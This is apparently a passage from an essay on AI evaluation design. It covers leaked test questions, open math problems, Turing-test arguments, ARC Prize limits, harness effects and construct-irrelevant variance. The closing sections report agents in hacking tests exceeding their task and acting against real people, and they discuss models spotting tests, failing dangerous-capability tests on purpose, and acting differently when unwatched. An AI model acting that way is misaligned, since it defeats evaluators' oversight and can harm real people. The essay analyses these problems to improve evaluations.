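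| Rounds of testing | Sound rounds, on average | Setting cost per sound round | Chance that the last round is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | $100,000 | 100% |
| 5 | 4.1 | $24,400 | 66% |
| 10 | 6.5 | $15,400 | 39% |
| 20 | 8.8 | $11,400 | 14% |

The first few rounds bring most of the saving. The setting cost per sound round never falls below $10,000, however long the setter continues, because the leak comes after ten rounds on average. A setter who doesn't notice the leak and runs 20 rounds will publish about 11 worthless results.

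One way to detect a leak is to keep some questions in reserve. If a model scores 80% on the regular questions but only 60% on equally hard ones from the reserve, the regular set has probably leaked. Many setters don't do this. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites a review of 17 tests for AI agents, 7 of which had no reserve.

A question can also lose its value without leaking. Esposito and Zhang's exposure z includes training on the same kind of question, which a developer can do after seeing a few published examples. New questions of the same kind then don't fully restore the test.

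Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping questions secret while they are in use but publishing how the setters chose and checked them. They assume that publishing questions only increases exposure, while publishing procedures makes setters more accountable, so their equations favour this policy. But outsiders can't find errors in questions they can't see, and the equations leave out this drawback. Nearly all of FrontierMath's problems were private, and about 18 months passed before Epoch AI announced fatal errors in a third of them. Publication might have exposed the errors sooner, but the problems would no longer have been secret.

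Sharing results creates a similar conflict. Several groups often pay to run the same model on the same test, and *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* suggests that they publish detailed records of their runs so that others can reuse them. This would save money, but a full record of an agent's work usually reveals the task.

### Questions nobody has answered

An unsolved problem has no answer key to leak. Zero Energy was already similar in this respect, since its builders hadn't planted a way in. Mathematics offers many such questions, and mathematicians' years of failed attempts are good evidence that they are hard, which spares the setter the work of establishing their difficulty.

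Choosing the problems still takes some work. The mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős. Erdős sometimes stated them ambiguously, so Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on the list went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but that some had been solved years earlier. A setter who doesn't search the literature may mistake a forgotten solution for a new discovery.

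Epoch AI's test FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of unsolved problems. *About FrontierMath* explains that a fixed list shows how many important problems AI systems fail to solve, whereas news reports mostly cover their successes. Epoch AI also grades the problems by importance and wants to see whether any solution requires a new theory rather than known techniques.

A computer program can check a proposed solution to any problem on this list. One problem asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid with 668 rows and columns in which every entry is 1 or −1 and any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. For example, the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) form a Hadamard matrix of order 2, because they agree in the first position and differ in the second. For order 668, a program has to compare 222,778 pairs of rows, which takes almost no time. Finding the grid is hard because there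 are 2^446,224 ways to fill it.

Epoch AI sells access to its checking programs, which lets it recover some of the value that Esposito and Zhang expect a test's maker to lose. But the test has to leave out many problems because a program can't check their solutions. Burnham says the bottleneck in making this test is finding problems that are interesting, unsolved and checkable by a program.

Most open problems ask for a proof, and proofs can take a lot of work to check, as the 30 graders of First Proof found. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that at least one of the four AI systems received a passing grade on seven of First Proof's ten problems.

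Computers can do most of this work if the solver writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, but this can be much easier than reading the proof. In October, an OpenAI model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a region that mathematicians had never been able to rule out. The paper is 199 pages long, but Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses a standard definition of the function.

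That proof was one of the results on 372 open problems that OpenAI released on a single day. Of those results, 42% came with complete Lean proofs. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues noted at the time that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

A typical result took an estimated $100 to $1,000 of computing. The model succeeded on about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems it attempted, so if failures cost as much as successes, each result cost about $1,100 to $11,000 once the failures are included. This is still cheap for a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve. The success rate also shows that a large collection of open problems can work as a test, because some are within reach of current models and most are not.

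Translating problems into a formal language is a bottleneck for now. The website Left to Solve, where people can send AI agents to work on open problems, lists 57,410 problems but has statements in the formal language Lean for only 1,939, or about 3%. This may change quickly, since Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November that AI's ability to put proofs into formal language is already changing mathematics.

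An unsolved problem can usually serve as a test only once. After somebody publishes a solution, the next model may reproduce it instead of solving the problem, as happened with Schwartz's Möbius-band problem in First Proof. To compare two models fairly, a setter has to give the problem to both before anyone publishes a solution.

The best-known problems are running out fast. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem.

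If the models solved another 32 problems every six months, they would finish the remaining 68 in about 13 months. If they instead solved 32% of the remaining problems every six months, 31 would be left after a year. The real pace could be slower, because they probably solved the easier problems first, or faster, because the models are still improving.

Thousands of less famous problems remain, and solving one often suggests another, as in Impagliazzo's chain. But a new problem has no record of failed attempts, so a setter who uses one has to find out in some other way whether it is hard.

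## What passing or failing under limits shows

Even a sound question with a correct answer key gives the setter only a pass or a fail. A solver may pass without the ability the setter meant to test, or fail only because the limits on answering were too tight.

### A machine that looks up its replies

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing machines by conversation. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass just by looking up its replies.

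Block imagines programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour, an enormous but finite number. They keep the conversations in which one side's replies make sense and store them in a machine. To give the machine a consistent personality, they write what Block's aunt Bertha might have said. When the judge types sentence A, the machine randomly picks a stored conversation that begins with A and types the next sentence in it, B. If the judge answers with C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B, C, and so on.

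Block thinks this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever thing it says. He compares it to someone called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The moves are brilliant, but they are not evidence that Jones is good at chess. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour matters, not the nature of its internal processes.

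If Block is right, a pass can't prove intelligence with certainty, because the judge sees only the replies. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that Block's machine is logically possible but calculates that it wouldn't fit in the universe.

English carries about one bit of information per character, so there are roughly 2^n plausible texts of n characters. Each extra character doubles the number of conversations the machine has to store. To set an upper limit on storage, Shieber supposes that a bit could fit into a cube 10^-35 metres across, which is about the smallest scale in current physics. That allows 10^105 bits per cubic metre. The part of the universe that could affect any given place has a volume of at most 10^79 cubic metres, so it could hold at most 10^184 bits. Shieber rounds this up to 10^200, or about 2^664.

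The machine therefore runs out of storage after about 670 characters of conversation, which is 140 words, or less than a minute of talk. The exact physical limit on storage hardly matters, because even 10^1200 bits would last only about 4,000 characters, or four minutes. By the same arithmetic, a one-terabyte disk would be full after 43 characters, about the length of one short question.

A judge can try only a few of the possible conversations, and the machine might have stored exactly those. Shieber deals with this by treating the judge's questions as a random sample. Suppose a machine can reply sensibly in at most half of all possible conversations. The chance that it does so in at least 75 out of 100 random ones is below e^(-100/16), or about 1 in 500. This bound is very cautious, and the exact chance is at most about 1 in 3.5 million. A machine that passes can therefore almost certainly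 handle more than half of all possible conversations. Storing only half of them would save no more space than making the conversations one character shorter.

The argument fails if the machine's programmers can predict the questions. Shieber notes that a judge who keeps to topics the programmers have prepared for will get an impressive transcript, and that someone reading it later can't tell that the topics were prepared. A published test has the same weakness, since any computer can store the answers to a few thousand questions.

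When the questions are unpredictable, though, a limit on the solver makes a pass mean more. There are about 8 × 10^19 pairs of ten-digit numbers, and a one-terabyte disk has only one bit for every ten million of them. If a program on that disk correctly adds twenty random pairs, it must be calculating the sums rather than looking them up. This shows only that the program can add, which a pocket calculator can also do. Shieber similarly claims only to have answered Block's objection, not to have shown that a pass proves intelligence.

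### Puzzles without the internet

The ARC Prize, an annual contest for AI systems, limits computation and outside help. Its puzzles, which the researcher François Chollet devised, show the solver a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In ARC-AGI-2, the version in use since 2025, at least two untrained members of the public solved each puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

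Under the ARC Prize rules for 2026, systems had no internet access, and entrants had to publish their code before receiving their official scores. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* explains that a system gets two tries at each grid and must match it exactly. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that ran for twelve hours on four L4 graphics chips, which are modest by the standards of AI companies.

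The internet ban prevents Jones's trick, because a system can't pass the puzzles on to a stronger solver. The cap on computation limits trial and error. Suppose each rule is a series of steps from a menu of 100, and a computer can try a million rules a second. It can try every three-step rule in one second and every five-step rule in just under three hours, but trying every seven-step rule would take about three years. If a system finds seven-step rules within twelve hours, it must have a way to narrow the search.

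The best entry in 2025 scored 24% and cost $0.20 per puzzle to run. In 2026, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, and three other teams also passed 85%, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

The caps apply only while a system is running, so they don't cover the computing used to train it. Frieder's entry, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, used an existing open model with 176 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, these would take up 352 gigabytes, while four L4 chips have 96 gigabytes of memory in total. Frieder made the model fit by removing parts of it and storing much of the rest at three bits per parameter. By contrast, Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69%. The winning results therefore show that a system can solve unfamiliar puzzles of this kind on modest hardware, but not how much of that ability came from its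 earlier training.

### A pass depends on the examiner

A coin toss is a fair way to decide who goes first if the person calling has only their eyes to go by. It would not be random enough if that person had sensors and a computer fast enough to predict how the coin would land. Computer scientists call a source of numbers *pseudorandom* against a given class of observers if no observer in that class can tell it from a truly random source.

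Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023), in *Pseudointelligence*, apply the same idea to AI models. They argue that a claim of intelligence makes sense only if it comes with a description of the evaluator. Let g be a model, let μ be a perfect example of the skill in question, and let e be an evaluator who asks some questions and then accepts or rejects. They measure how well the evaluator can tell the two apart by

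distinction = |P(e accepts g) − P(e accepts μ)|.

If this is no greater than some small number ε, the evaluator can't reliably distinguish the model from the real thing.

Suppose a model has a 95% chance of getting each sum right, independently of the others, and evaluators accept only perfect scores. An evaluator who asks one sum accepts the model 95% of the time and a perfect adder every time, so the distinction between them is 0.05. An evaluator who asks ten sums accepts the model about 60% of the time, which raises the distinction to about 0.40. For an evaluator who asks 100 sums, it is above 0.99. If the largest distinction allowed, ε, is 0.05, the model can pass for a perfect adder with the first evaluator but not with the other two.

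The full definition applies to the process that trains models, not to a single model. That process receives examples of a skill, and a second process uses different examples of the same skill to build an evaluator. The first process is pseudointelligent if, for every skill in a stated set, it very probably produces a model that the evaluator can't distinguish from the real skill.

Murty and colleagues conclude that evaluators need more resources as developers spend more on models. They also argue that an evaluator derived from the model itself can't support a claim that the model is intelligent. An evaluator derived from a model that misclassifies 91 as prime, for example, would mark that mistake as correct. They leave the calculation of how many examples each side needs for later work, so for now the definition mainly guides what a test report should include.

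A pass against a wider class of evaluators is a stronger result. A pass can also support a conclusion beyond the test itself, as in Shieber's argument, but that argument holds only if the solver's storage is limited and nobody can predict the judge's questions.

### The same model, with and without its notes

A failure also depends on the conditions. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize launched in March 2026, consists of simple games without instructions. The solver has to explore each game, work out the goal and reach it. People can solve all the games.

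In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for one model with two *harnesses*. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test by showing it the state of the game and passing on its moves. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations.

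| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter score | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra lost 37.3 points with the Standard harness and 1.4 with the other harness. Nearly all of its failures therefore came from the combination of the model and the harness, not from an inability to work out the games. More reasoning also made the whole test cheaper because the model needed fewer moves, so a setter who capped reasoning to save money could have paid more for a lower score.

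OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with retained reasoning and condensed conversations switched on.

Newer models show the same gap. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a provider adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the Standard harness with 81.2%.

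The Standard harness treats all models alike, so it is a reasonable way to compare models from different companies, but failing under it is weak evidence that a model can't play the games. How much extra resources help also varies by task. On Anthropic's take-home test, Claude Opus 4.5 gained only a little from much longer runs.

Testing a model at several budgets makes a failure easier to interpret. With the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score was still rising at the highest setting, so 62.7% may not have been its limit even with that harness. A score that stops rising well below 100% is better evidence that the model lacks the ability, but it isn't conclusive, because the model may instead lack a tool that extra reasoning can't replace. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots the cost per task next to each score, so readers can see part of the budget behind a failure.

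### When real users have longer than the test

These limits matter most when evaluators want to show that a model can't do something dangerous, such as break into a company's network, because a real attacker may have much more time than the test allowed.

Suppose a model needs a median of 40 hours to break into a certain network, and its times vary as much as those of the two solvers in the earlier example. It would succeed 4% of the time in a ten-hour test, but 92% of the time if an attacker let it run for five days. An evaluator who saw only the ten-hour results might conclude that the model was nearly harmless.

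More attempts have a similar effect. If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of success, there is an 82% chance that the model fails all ten attempts in a test. An attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once, if nobody notices and stops the earlier ones. Ten failures out of ten are weak evidence because, at the usual 95% confidence level, they can't rule out a success rate as high as 26%.

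Evaluators can reduce this problem by giving the model the tools a real attacker would have, but this carries its own risks. The UK's AI Security Institute gave agents internet access in its hacking tests for this reason. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that in a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and used that access to act against real people. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By October it could resume most of its testing. Such controls make a test safer, but a model's failure is less reassuring if they take away something a real attacker could use.

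Evaluators can also make a test easier than the real task, as the institute did by leaving the Zero Energy network undefended. A model that fails such a test, even with plenty of time and good tools, will probably fail against a defended network.

### Two equally hard questions

Solvers can also fail a question for reasons unrelated to the ability the setter wants to measure. Testing specialists call that ability the *construct*, and they call score differences that come from anything else *construct-irrelevant variance*. Common causes are obscure wording, trivia and haste.

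Suppose a setter wants to measure reasoning about proportions, and writes these two questions:

- A disease affects 1% of people. A test for it is positive for 90% of people who have the disease and 10% of people who don't. What share of those who test positive have the disease?
- A shop has a great gross of pencils and sells a quarter of them. How many are left?

The answer to the disease question is about 8%. Out of 1,000 people, ten have the disease and nine of them test positive, but so do 99 of the 990 healthy people. The answer to the pencil question is 1,296, because a great gross is 1,728. Anyone who knows the term can do the rest easily.

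Suppose half the candidates are good at proportions. On the disease question, 70% of them and 10% of the others succeed, which makes 40% overall. On the pencil question, 40% of each group know the term and answer correctly, so the overall figure is again 40%. The two questions are equally hard, but a correct answer to the pencil question doesn't help show whether a candidate is good at proportions.

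The table compares two ten-question tests for these candidates. One contains only questions like the one about the disease. The other asks about old units in five of its ten questions, and candidates know either all of the units or none. The average score on each test is 4 out of 10. The percentages are shares of the variance, a standard measure of how widely scores differ.

| Reason for differences in scores | Ten reasoning questions | Five reasoning questions and five on old units |
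|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about proportions | 86% | 25% |
| Knowledge of old units | 0% | 67% |
| Chance | 14% | 8% |

On the mixed test, a high score mainly shows that someone knows old units. The setter may have spent a whole afternoon hunting for obscure units, but that effort produced the wrong kind of difficulty. Keeping only the questions that solvers get wrong doesn't fix this, because it doesn't distinguish between the two questions.

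If candidates had only 20 seconds for the disease question, many good reasoners would fail because they are slow at arithmetic. Whether arithmetic speed is relevant depends on the purpose of the test, as with time limits in medical examinations. If ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure how well models work out unfamiliar games, most of the points that GPT-6 Astra lost with the Standard harness were lost for an irrelevant reason, unless choosing which notes to keep is part of that skill.

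A setter can check for irrelevant difficulty by removing the suspected obstacle. If nearly everyone solves the pencil question once the setter defines "great gross", the term was the whole difficulty. The result may differ between people and AI models, because most language models have probably seen the term in training and would find the question easy from the start.

### Solvers that recognise a test

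A test that took a lot of effort to make hard may still not resemble real use. A learner taking a driving test knows that the examiner is watching. Passing is good evidence that the learner *can* keep to the speed limit, but weaker evidence that they *will* do so alone on an empty road.

AI models often suspect they are being tested, too. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that one model considered that it might be under evaluation in 96% of cases. OpenAI has found that its newer models can often recognise a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that suspects a test may then give the answers evaluators expect.

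Passing a test of ability is still strong evidence of that ability when a model recognises that it is being tested, because knowing that a mathematics problem comes from an exam doesn't reveal the answer. Failing is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because a model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities could fail on purpose.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested distorts tests of behaviour much more. Suppose a model breaks a certain rule 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of the test cases, evaluators will see it break the rule in about 1.8% of them. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real cases, it will break the rule in about 18% of all real cases, ten times as often. Adding more test cases of the same kind would make the 1.8% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 18%.

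These rates are invented. The institute's finding doesn't by itself show that the model behaves differently in real use. A model can consider that it may be in a test and still act as it would otherwise. It may also suspect a test just as often when working for real users. To find out, evaluators would have to compare how the model behaves in cases that look like tests and in cases that don't.

Harder questions may make a test easier to recognise. People rarely ask for the one person who fits six unrelated clues, and physicists seldom ask for help with a polished problem that has a single checkable answer. A setter can spend 40 hours on such a problem without making it look more like ordinary work. AIAIAI.FYI recommends realistic data and realistic responses from the model's tools, because inconsistencies can reveal that a task is a test.

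Evaluators can also watch what models do outside tests. AIAIAI.FYI reports that OpenAI monitors its models during training and when its own staff use them. Developers commonly use one AI model to review another's actions and written reasoning while it works. But the AI Security Institute finds that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.
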